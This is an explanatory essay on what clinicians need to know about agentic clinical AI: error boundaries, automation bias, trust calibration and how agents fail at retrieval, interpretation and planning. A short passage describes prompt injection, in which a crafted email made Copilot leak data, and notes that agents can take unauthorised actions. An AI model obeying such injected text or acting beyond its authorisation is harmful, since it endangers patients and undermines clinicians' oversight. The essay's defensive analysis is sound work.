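# Clinicians' mental models of AI systems: what they should contain and how documentation and training shape them

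## What a mental model is and what makes a clinical system agentic

Clinicians now supervise AI systems that write visit notes, summarise medical records, answer medical questions and prepare orders for tests and drugs. To supervise a system, they need some idea of what it does, when it gets things right and how it goes wrong. These beliefs are the clinician's mental model of the system. Clinicians form it through training, using the system, reading its documentation, and seeing warnings and ratings on the screen. It can be accurate, incomplete or wrong, and the clinician may be unable to tell which.

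In a hypothetical case, a family physician is about to see a 71-year-old woman who left another hospital last week after treatment for heart failure. An AI system has already searched her record, written a one-page summary and queued three orders: a blood test for potassium and kidney function, a referral to cardiology, and a renewal of spironolactone, a heart failure drug that can raise potassium. The summary is well written and the orders are consistent with it. But the hospital stopped the spironolactone because her potassium had risen to a dangerous level, and the only record of that is a scanned discharge letter. The system relied on the medication list, which nobody has updated. The physician has four minutes. Rereading the whole chart would take twenty and defeat the purpose of having the system, but signing everything unread would renew the drug. She will therefore check only some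 things, and she will choose them using her mental model of the system, including where she thinks it tends to make mistakes.

### The basic terms

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a system does, when it succeeds and how it fails. The person uses these beliefs to predict the system's behaviour. For example, a physician who believes that the system draws on the medication list but not scanned letters expects an outdated drug list for any patient who has just come from another hospital, so she opens the letter.

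She has predicted a failure mode, which is a recurring way a system goes wrong, with a trigger, an appearance and a consequence. Here the trigger is a drug change recorded only in a scan, the appearance is a fluent summary with no visible gap, and the consequence is a prescription for a drug that another team stopped. The error boundary is the line between the cases a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. In this example, it might separate patients whose whole history is in one hospital's record from patients who have been treated elsewhere. A physician who knows both the failure mode and the error boundary knows what to look for and in which patients.

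Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A physician shows this bias by reading the discharge letter and signing the renewal anyway because it was ready in the queue. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links the bias to time pressure and heavy workload. It notes that hospitals often adopt AI to reduce workload, but clinicians may get that relief by reading less carefully. AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly, especially a reliable one. A complacent physician might never open the letter because the last forty summaries were fine.

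Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Here, the physician does this by signing the blood test and the referral and deleting the drug renewal. Deleting all three would be a mistake because the patient needs the potassium test. Trust calibration means matching the scrutiny given to an output to the chance that it is wrong, so she glances at the referral and checks the renewal closely. A well-calibrated physician can still miss an error, since she has only focused her effort where errors are more likely.

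### Three kinds of system, and what each asks a clinician to predict

A sepsis risk score turns a set list of inputs, such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory values, into a number by the same rule every time. The scoping review *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes most older medical AI similarly, as models that map inputs directly to one task-specific output. The clinician has to predict for which patients the score will be too high or too low, and whether an input is missing or out of date. This can be hard to find out, but the list of things to know is short, and for a fixed score it stays the same until someone revises the score.

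A language model that answers questions takes free text and returns free text. The best-known American example is OpenEvidence, where clinicians type medical questions. The clinician has to predict whether the answer is true, whether it leaves out something that matters for this patient, and whether different wording would have changed it. She can check the answer against her own knowledge, but she often asks about topics outside her specialty, where she knows less. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a JAMA study in which about 70% of surgeons' questions to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics. A model's good exam results don't help her much either. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a blinded evaluation on 620 questions that physicians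 in 30 specialties had really asked, because most earlier evaluations had used hypothetical or exam-style questions. In the clinician's favour, she wrote the question herself, she sees the whole answer, and nothing happens in the patient's record until she acts.

An agentic clinical system carries out a clinical or administrative task over several steps, choosing actions such as searching a record or drafting an order. It is commonly built around a language model. Fan and colleagues describe how developers add ways to break a task into parts, keep intermediate results in memory, retrieve outside information, call tools (other software, such as a records search or a scheduling program), monitor progress and revise after feedback. To prepare for a visit, such a system might read the latest notes, look up the medications, compare them with a guideline and draft orders, with each result shaping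 the next step. The clinician therefore has to predict the system's actions as well as its answer, including which records it opens or skips, what it does when a search finds nothing, when it stops to ask, and what it has already changed.

She mostly sees the end of that course. According to the Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a clinician using older decision support reviews a single recommendation, whereas an early error in a multi-step sequence can carry forward into output that looks coherent but is clinically incorrect. In the spironolactone case, the summary and the renewal agree because both come from the same outdated list, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

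Vendors and researchers use the word "agentic" loosely. Fan and colleagues included studies of systems that pursued a goal over several steps and used at least one mechanism such as planning, tools, memory or revision, regardless of what their makers called them. They provisionally counted 557 such studies from January 2022 to July 2026. These studies mainly use public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert assessments, so they offer clinicians little evidence of how an agentic system behaves in a working clinic.

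*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), an interview study from a mostly Stanford-based team, found the term "agentic" used just as loosely among 20 people who build, install or use healthcare AI in the United States. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use. Clinicians and the people who install the systems tended to mean a workflow with concrete steps that software carries out. One interviewee would not call most current products agentic because they do only one task well. So two people can agree that a product is an agent and still expect quite different behaviour from it.

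### Agentic products in clinical use in 2026

Epic, the market leader in electronic health records, has three named assistants: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing and operations. Chart with Art, which drafts the clinician's note and queues orders, is the closest to the invented case. It launched in February 2026 in several outpatient specialties, with home care due in April, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. In February at least seven organisations were using AI Charting, apparently the same tool under an earlier name. In TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, Epic vice president Corey Miller described it as "more of a passive scribe" for now. Epic wants it to become an active assistant that shows blood pressure trends and obtains insurance authorisations while the patient is still in the room.

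A queued order waits for a signature, but some of Epic's other functions go further. Jackie Gerhart, the company's chief medical officer, told TechTarget about a tool that reads a chest X-ray report, enters an incidental finding in the patient's record and schedules the follow-up appointment. She didn't mention a clinician confirming the finding. At Ochsner Health in New Orleans, patients have rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments through Emmie, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart*. Epic also has Ergo Visit, in which Art and Emmie together assemble topics for an appointment. Ergo Visit is still limited to Ochsner and five other physicians, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026).

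Two further developments make agents' behaviour harder to predict from one hospital to the next. With Agent Factory, health systems can build their own agents on Epic's platform and supply them with local policies. Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that in October Epic enabled its agents to fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' software. An enterprise AI executive interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues had argued that vendors' agents belong close to the data they were built for. A physician who changes employer may now use an agent that has the same name but different connections and fails in different ways.

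Other vendors advertise more independence. Heidi, which began with software for transcribing visits, launched Heidi II in October. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) presented it as a move from documenting visits to carrying out tasks. Epic is still exploring agents that handle routine visits, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026).

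### How many clinicians use them

The most careful figures on physicians' use of AI come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. It found that 72% use at least one AI function, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who are unsure which AI functions their practice offers. 39% of physicians use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarise charts and 17% to help with diagnosis.

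Later figures are higher. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported on a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% of whom had used AI for work in the past year. Among primary care doctors, 47% had used it to summarise or retrieve information from records. Part of the gap comes from the question, because having used AI within a year is a looser test than having it in one's practice now. But use has also grown. OpenEvidence went from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to data the company supplied to a study that three of its employees co-wrote.

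These numbers mix all three kinds of system. A physician who "summarises charts with AI" may be pasting text into a chatbot or approving the work of an agent. Epic's claim that more than 85% of its customers use its AI in some capacity has the same problem, and the figure covers organisations, however few of their clinicians use the tool. The evidence on agents in particular is weak. In Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), a press release for a market report, 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators said they had at least one agentic workflow running. The firm picked the panel and warns against reading the result as a national rate. The Digital Medicine Society estimates that roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained deployment, so counting launches also overstates lasting use.

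### Autonomous in the brochure, supervised in the clinic

Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues asked 20 interviewees how independently current systems work. Nearly all said the systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One called them "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that makes a clinical judgement by itself. Besides technical weakness, interviewees cited clinicians' continuing legal responsibility for the patient, and a startup founder said that society has no framework for letting a system that is sometimes wrong operate alone when the stakes are high. Agents were being used in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment), and in decision support with human sign-off. For instance, an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators cut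 the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect.

The twenty interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues do not support all of their conclusions. They write that no fully autonomous AI exists in clinical care, but the Digital Medicine Society lists autonomous screening tools for diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. Those tools do one narrow task, so the claim holds up better for multi-step systems. They also describe autonomy as decreasing in deployment, but interviews from a single five-month period cannot establish a trend. Most interviewees worked in academic centres, technology companies or research, and few were frontline clinicians. The interviews ended before Epic's 2026 releases, but Epic's charting tool still fits their account because a person signs what it drafts and queues.

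When a person checks most outputs before they reach the patient, the number of errors that get through depends on how good that check is. Suppose 5 in every 100 drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches one of those five lets through four times as many errors as a reviewer who catches four, even though the software is the same. Time and authority to overrule the system account for part of the difference between two such reviewers. Another part is where they look, which comes from their mental models. A supervisor's beliefs are therefore a safety component, just as a filter in the code is.

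Hospitals cannot take clinicians' review of AI output for granted. AHRQ describes the clinician as the final filter on that output and cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. The Digital Medicine Society says that "human in the loop" names a position in a workflow, but that real oversight requires time, information and authority, which many current implementations do not consistently provide.

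Marketing can directly distort the component. A physician who takes the word "autonomous" literally may assume that the system has checked its own work, when the vendor expects her to check it. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe how developers deflect responsibility by calling their product a mere tool and hospitals by pointing to the vendor's promises, while American malpractice law holds the physician liable both for following harmful advice and for ignoring good advice. They want regulators to make vendors disclose both the level of autonomy they designed a system for and the level they advertise. The physician would have learned from such a disclosure that nobody had checked the spironolactone order before it reached her, though it would not have shown her the scanned letter.

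## What an accurate mental model would contain

A physician who learns that nobody has checked an order knows she must check it, but she still has to decide where to look. An accurate mental model of the AI system would cover seven things: what developers built it to do, what information it can reach, how accurate it is on different types of case, what its errors look like, what it may do without approval and whether anyone can undo it, how and when it changes, and how its accuracy compares with her own. Each lets her answer a question that comes up while she works.

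### What the system is for and what it has to work with

An accurate mental model includes the task the system was built and tested for. A tool that summarises charts for family doctors may leave out a bad reaction to an anaesthetic twenty years ago, which an anaesthetist needs to know first. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) argues that success with one combination of condition, stage of care, setting, professional role and task is very weak evidence of success with another. It cites analyses of radiology AI in which fewer than 6% of models kept their original performance on outside data. The paper's categories produce billions of combinations, more than anyone could test or remember, but a physician can manage with the few distinctions that change accuracy a lot, such as whether the patient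 is a child or has records at several hospitals.

A clinician who knows what information the system can reach can consider what she knows that it doesn't have. In the spironolactone case, the missing information was in a scanned letter. Other information never enters the record. Safavi-Naini and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no access to bodily cues, such as how ill a patient looks, unless someone has turned them into data.

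A patient's goals are often missing from the system's input too. In the Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026), physicians describe a retired teacher whose symptom checker favoured an invasive procedure for a heart rhythm problem. She mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren, so medication with monitoring suited her better. The headline overstates the limitation, since a patient or doctor can type such a goal into the system, but the clinician needs to know whether anyone has done so.

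Sometimes the AI system lacks a fact that the clinician has to supply from memory. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes an intensive care physician, Raja-Elie Abdulnour, whose patient tested positive for streptococcal pneumonia. He remembered that the patient had also tested positive months earlier, and wondered whether the new result was a trace of the old infection. OpenEvidence confirmed that this was possible and gave references, and he kept the patient on broad antibiotics. Later testing supported the decision. The tool provided the general medical knowledge, but Abdulnour questioned the result because he knew the patient's history.

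### How often it errs and what an error looks like

Clinicians need to know how accurate a system is for different types of cases, because an overall figure doesn't show how likely an output is to be wrong for a particular patient. AHRQ gives the example of a sepsis model whose training cases came mostly from intensive care. The model may treat being in intensive care as a sign of sepsis and underestimate the risk on general wards, even in patients with clear symptoms. A ward nurse who knows this will be less reassured by a low score than a nurse in intensive care.

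An error rate is also hard to interpret without a description of the errors. AHRQ reports that AI scribes introduced errors into 70% of notes in one evaluation, while another evaluation found that 7.1% of AI-drafted replies to patients posed a severe risk of harm. The first rate covers notes with errors, while the second covers only drafts that could do serious harm, so comparing them doesn't show which tool is more dangerous. A clinician needs to know how often a system makes mistakes that would change what she does.

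A clinician also needs to know what a wrong output would look like. AHRQ notes that language models often present false statements in a confident tone, so tone doesn't help her spot errors. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician reported that a scribe recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. The word is common in psychiatric notes, so a colleague reading it the next day would have no reason to doubt it. Only someone who was in the room could catch the mistake, preferably while they still remembered the consultation clearly.

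Clinicians can find other errors by checking the AI's output against the record. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes an error that researchers planted in a diagnostic exercise. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, for a woman whose symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle weakness. It supported the suggestion with an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in muscles, that the physicians had never received. Looking for the test result would have exposed the error. An omission is harder to find because the output contains nothing to look up, so the clinician has to read the source.

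### What it may do and when it changes

With an agentic system, the clinician also needs to know what the system has already done and whether it can be undone. Safavi-Naini and colleagues distinguish three levels of authority. In monitoring, the AI observes and gives feedback but doesn't influence the current decision. In augmentation, a person considers the AI's output along with other information. In automation, the AI replaces the person's work on that step, and somebody verifies the result afterwards. A single product can operate at all three levels. In their example, a system follows a patient's heart rhythm through a wearable patch and detects abnormal rhythms on its own, but must get a clinician's confirmation before it sends an ambulance.

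A clinician who thinks of the whole product as "supervised" can be right about its orders but wrong about its messages. Its actions also differ in how easily she can undo them. She can delete a queued prescription with a click, but once the pharmacy has dispensed the drug, she has to reach the patient, and she can't take back an alarming test result the patient has already read. Safavi-Naini and colleagues warn that interface choices can give a system more authority in practice than its label allows. A button that signs twelve orders at once would be one such choice.

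A physician's knowledge of an AI system can go out of date, so she has to check whether it still holds. The developer may replace the underlying model, the hospital may connect a new source of records, or the patients may change while the software stays the same. The Digital Medicine Society reports that performance degrades when organisations deploy systems in environments they were not designed for, or monitor them too weakly to detect failure early. An improvement can also make her knowledge wrong. If an update lets the system read scanned letters and she still opens every one, she wastes time she could spend on a newer weakness. She needs a notice that describes each change, its date and the cases it affects.

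### Whether the clinician would do better

The last item, how the software compares with the clinician, depends on the clinician as well as the software. A kidney specialist and a surgeon may get the same answer about a kidney drug, and the surgeon may have good reason to rely on it more. The comparison also depends on the task. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, written by a physician who studies medical decisions, cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model reached 78% accuracy on complex published cases and diagnosed real emergency patients better than experienced doctors. The physician argues that doctors remain better at choosing among several reasonable treatments. Evidence on such choices is thinner because they often have no single correct answer to score. Because o1 dates from 2024, the diagnostic results may already understate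 what newer models can do.

Clinicians often don't know their own error rate, which they need to compare with the AI system's. A physician who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it if the patient goes to another hospital. She can easily overrate her accuracy on the cases where she gets the least feedback.

### When to rely on the system

A clinician should rely on the system for a type of case when its expected loss from error is less than her own plus the value of the time she would spend working the case out herself. Expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the average harm per error. In symbols, the condition is *p* × *h* < *q* × *g* + *c*, where *p* and *h* are the system's error rate and average harm per error, *q* and *g* are the clinician's, and *c* is the value of her time.

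Suppose 80% of cases are common and 20% are unusual, and a tool is right in 96% of the common cases and 66% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%. The clinician is right in 80% of each group. If every error does equal harm and time doesn't matter, 1,000 cases turn out as follows.

| What the clinician does | Errors in 800 common cases | Errors in 200 unusual cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
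| Decides every case herself | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Always accepts the tool's answer | 32 | 68 | 90% |
| Accepts it only in common cases | 32 | 40 | 92.8% |
| Accepts it only in unusual cases | 160 | 68 | 77.2% |

The clinician in the last row handles routine cases herself and uses the tool when a patient puzzles her. Many people would use a tool this way, but here it makes her less accurate than she would be without it. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reaches the compatible conclusion that frequent wrong advice combined with high trust can make clinicians perform worse than they would unaided.

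*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation study, draws on three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants in which reliance rose steadily with the AI's accuracy. In the worked example, a clinician who knows only that the AI is 90% accurate would do best to accept all its output. Knowing the error boundary as well prevents another 28 errors per 1,000 cases.

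To get that benefit, she has to recognise unusual cases. Each unusual case she decides herself, instead of accepting the tool's answer, prevents 0.14 errors on average, and each common case she decides herself adds 0.16. Deciding cases herself therefore reduces errors only if more than about 53% of those cases are unusual. If she recognises half of the unusual cases and mistakes the same number of common ones for unusual, overall accuracy is 89.8%, slightly worse than if she accepted all the tool's answers.

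Asking physicians to judge when to trust a tool may not be enough to improve their diagnoses. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a study of 20 physicians at a Japanese university, in which one of two groups had to make that judgement. They judged correctly in 61.5% of cases. Their diagnoses were right in 54.5% of those cases and in 20.8% of the rest, but overall they did no better than the control group (41.5% against 46%, a difference that could easily be chance). The gap between 54.5% and 20.8% does not prove that better calibration would improve diagnosis, since an easy case may make both judgements easier.

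Whether the clinician should handle a case herself can also depend on how much harm each kind of error does. In common cases she errs five times as often as the tool, so, leaving time aside, she should take those cases back only if the tool's average error does more than five times as much harm as hers. That could be true if the tool's typical error is renewing a drug that has already raised a patient's potassium to a dangerous level and hers is ordering a blood test a week early.

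She can also check the tool's answer without redoing the whole case. Suppose a three-minute check catches half of the tool's errors. In five hours she could check 100 cases, and she would catch two errors if the cases were common and 17 if they were unusual. Abdulnour read every word of the answer he got and looked at the references, which made sense for one question about a patient on a ventilator, but he could not do that for every line of every summary.

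Overruling a tool can burden a clinician with more than the time it takes to find the error. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. To override it, the endocrinologist must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, and the patient suffers if the tool was right. These burdens may push a clinician towards accepting an output she believes is wrong.

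### Four zones for dividing the work

In the worked example, the clinician can only choose between the tool's answer and her own. A broader way to divide the work depends on relative accuracy (whether the human or the AI is right more often) and complementarity of errors (how much their errors fall on different cases). Together these define four zones, each with its own workflow: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution.

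The unusual cases from the worked example show why complementarity matters. Out of 100 such cases, the clinician gets 20 wrong and the tool gets 34 wrong. If the tool's errors include all 20 of hers, it is never right when she is wrong, so she gains nothing by consulting it and should decide alone, as the name "human-dominant" implies. If their errors never coincide, at least one of them is always right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 7 cases, and a perfect method of choosing between their answers would be about 93% accurate.

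That makes a combined workflow worthwhile, but someone still has to choose correctly. Hybrid review would suit work where clinician and tool can each catch the other's mistakes on sight, such as a visit note in which the software picks up a forgotten dose and the physician corrects the description of the patient's mood. Disagreement resolution would suit cases where neither can tell on sight who is right. If their errors never coincide, clinician and tool disagree in 54 of the 100 unusual cases. The clinician is right in 34 of these and the tool in 20, so if she always sides with herself, her accuracy stays at 80%. To do better, she needs further evidence, such as a repeat test, the original letter or a colleague's opinion. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) calls such disagreements a particularly thorny issue.

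An AI's agreement with a physician is useful evidence only if the two opinions are independent. Bihorac describes a randomised trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft that included an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges between physicians and an AI. When the AI had received the physician's list of three diagnoses, its answer contained all three in 48% of cases. When the AI answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in 3% of cases. If a physician tells the AI what she suspects, its agreement may therefore reflect her input rather than an independent assessment.

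The AI-dominant zone is the most contested. In the common cases, the clinician gets 20 in 100 wrong and the tool gets 4 wrong. If those 4 are among her 20, she will catch none of them on review, and every correct answer she overrules becomes an error. In an August 2026 JAMA essay reported by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla apply this reasoning to medicine more widely. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so human review is likely to make results worse.

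That argument depends heavily on the word "consistently." The tool in the worked example is ten points better than the clinician overall, but accepting all its output would still be a mistake because it is worse on unusual cases. The evidence also depends on who reviewed the AI's output. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone has outperformed people using AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that many participants had never used advanced generative AI before, so reviewers with better mental models might worsen the AI's results less.

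Some objections would stand even if the accuracy claim were correct. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, replies that the essay neglects what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. But a physician can be accountable for a decision without rechecking every step behind it, so a hospital could accept their position and still let software handle some steps alone.

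RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a different division of labour, in which the AI goes first, the doctor goes first, or each takes different cases. A trauma centre might let the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and the doctor go first when teaching residents. The doctor would go first then because residents need practice, not because the tool is less accurate in the daytime. A hospital that divides work by the four zones would have to account separately for aims such as teaching, as well as for harm and the effort of checking.

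### How much technical understanding a clinician needs

Some authors want clinicians to learn how language models work. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, explains the models' failures by the way they predict likely words from patterns in text. A model may link cough with pneumonia and give too little weight to the words "denies fever". It may treat the absence of fever as evidence against infection in a patient on steroids, although steroids suppress fever. If its training data end in late 2024, it may not suggest bird flu in a California dairy farmer with flu-like symptoms. The article advises clinicians to ask a model the same question in two ways and check whether its reasoning stays consistent.

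This knowledge carries over from one product to the next and lets a clinician anticipate failures that nobody has yet recorded. It may also make her more careful. *Symbiotic intelligence in health care*, in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, says that understanding how a system works and why it makes a suggestion can help reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but a physician who can explain hallucinations can still miss one in a busy clinic.

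The opposing view is that knowing where a tool errs is enough. The decision rule supports this, since it requires error rates, harms and costs but not an explanation of how the software produces its answers. Safavi-Naini and colleagues likewise want the field to ask in which situations, and for whom, a system has proved reliable. Bihorac, who teaches AI in medicine, can explain how a model comes to cite a test that nobody ordered, but her most important recommendation is to track each tool's performance in use.

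The Cleveland Clinic article's examples show why such records matter. They illustrate what a language model might do, but not how often any product does it. Some may not apply to a particular tool, since a model that searches current literature could find a bird flu outbreak that began after its training ended. The spironolactone mistake happened because the system couldn't access a letter, and a careful human working from the same medication list could have made the same mistake.

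Studies of explanations bear on the dispute indirectly, because they test the reasons a system gives for a particular output rather than teaching about how the technology works. A review in Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis (2025) found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI but could lead them to rely on it too much. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed evaluation framework, cites evidence that some kinds of explanation make trust calibration worse. However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Good explanations contributed, as did signals of confidence and feedback on the system's past performance. These findings suggest that clinicians who feel they understand an answer still need to know how often such answers are right.

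The case for performance records is stronger once a tool has been in use long enough to have them. Before that, or just after a major update, clinicians have little to go on except general knowledge of how such systems fail. They need to know only that fluent text may be false, that wording can change the answer, and that training data have an end date. For an agentic system, they should also know which records and programs it connects to, which they can learn without understanding neural networks. Researchers could test the two positions directly by teaching one group of clinicians how language models work, giving another group the error record of a particular tool, and comparing how well each group catches that tool's mistakes.

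## How agentic clinical systems fail, step by step

Suppose the family physician's next patient is a 78-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. He takes 20 mg of rivaroxaban a day to prevent clots. The kidneys clear part of the drug, so doctors usually lower the dose to 15 mg when creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is 50 ml a minute or less. The physician asks an agentic system to check whether the dose is still right for his kidney function and to prepare any change.

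For a man, the estimate is (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × creatinine), where creatinine is a waste product measured in the blood in mg/dl. He weighs 70 kg and his latest creatinine is 1.5, so his clearance is about 40 and he needs the lower dose. To work this out and act on it, the system has to retrieve his results, interpret them, plan the change, run a calculator, draft the orders and report back.

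Fan and colleagues list eleven failure modes of medical agents, with the stage at which each arises and possible remedies. The failures include retrieving outdated evidence, choosing the wrong tool, making errors in calculation code and taking unauthorised actions. The list is useful, but it does not show how often each failure occurs.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results for agents working on patient records. Its 100 tasks were adapted from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist who answers from the record. Each agent worked on altered, de-identified Stanford records in a test version of a record system, and a task took 27 tool calls on average. The tasks had 670 checkpoints in total. Programs checked whether the right orders existed, and a language model graded much of the reasoning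 and the notes. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, fully completed 46.3% of all tasks and 41.0% of prescribing tasks.

### Finding the information

The main failure at retrieval is overlooking something that is in the record. Suppose an outside laboratory filed the man's latest creatinine under an unusual code. The system searches under the usual one, finds last year's value of 1.0, calculates a clearance of 60 and leaves the dose unchanged. The physician sees a real laboratory value and correct arithmetic. The date beside the creatinine would reveal the mistake, but if the report omits the date, she has to open the laboratory results herself.

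A long record can cause the same problem. In PhysicianBench, the software cut off any search result longer than 10,000 characters and prompted the model to narrow its search. If the model continues without doing so, it is working from only part of the record, and its final note may not show this.

Failures to retrieve data made up 12.4% of failed checkpoints, averaged over the 12 models. The share could be higher in ordinary practice, because the benchmark left out images and so could not test whether an agent finds a drug change in a scanned letter. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) tested agents on a simpler task, answering questions from records held in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The best system answered 77% of questions correctly, which the paper calls well below the bar for autonomous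 clinical use.

Retrieved text can also change what an agent does, because a language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. This weakness is called prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. In a clinic, such text might arrive in a patient's message or an outside document. The physician might see an action she never requested, or nothing at all if the agent only sent data elsewhere, so she or the hospital's technical staff would need a log of the agent's actions.

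### Interpreting what it finds

A system can retrieve the right facts but misinterpret them. Liu and colleagues reproduce a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol. Long use of steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed the signal that drives the glands. The model retrieved her diagnoses, drugs and results, but took a high level of the hormone renin as proof that the glands themselves had failed, so it recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces a different hormone that her body still made. The drug could have raised her blood pressure and lowered her potassium.

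A physician reading that plan would see a confident diagnosis supported by a real test result. To catch the error, she would have to ask what caused the condition and check the record for that cause. The steroid eye drops were on the medication list.

Clinical reasoning accounted for 50.4% of failed checkpoints on average, and 42.5% for GPT-5.5. The category is broad, and a closer analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 found few outright wrong conclusions. More often the model's approach was broadly correct but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

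The record may be wrong, and models often build on a false detail instead of flagging it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented test, sign or condition. On average, the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail 66% of the time. A warning in the prompt cut this average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports a range of 50% to 82% across models. One response described "Helkand Disease", which does not exist, as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

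These figures do not show how often models spread errors from ordinary charts. The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the experiment as unlike real-world use because the researchers planted the falsehoods. A real chart is more likely to contain another patient's allergy than an invented disease. The allergy could be harder to catch, since nothing in a model's medical knowledge would contradict it. The physician would see a sensible remark about the allergy, and to find the error she would have to trace it to the original entry or ask the patient.

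### Planning before the evidence is in

Suppose the system finds the right creatinine, calculates a clearance of 40 and plans to reduce the dose to 15 mg, but does not investigate why the creatinine rose. Last month the man started naproxen, a painkiller that can damage the kidneys and makes bleeding more likely in someone taking rivaroxaban. The physician sees the correct dose and a sound reason for it. She will find the naproxen only if she asks what else could explain the result, or checks which drugs he has started since his last normal test.

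Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on an answer before looking for the evidence that would change it. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for it with a simulated oral exam, in which a model received a brief description of a patient and had to ask for the history, examination findings and test results before giving a diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35% of cases, compared with 69% when it received all the information at the start. Much of its difficulty therefore came from deciding what to ask and using the answers as they came.

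The researchers then had a language model sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to faulty hypotheses, 291 to premature closure, 90 to inadequate investigations and 9 to diagnosis codes. The first two make up 87% of the total. This split is only a rough guide because the paper leaves a placeholder where the number of classified cases should be, and each model took the exam only once. The patients also came from published case reports, which tend to describe unusual illnesses.

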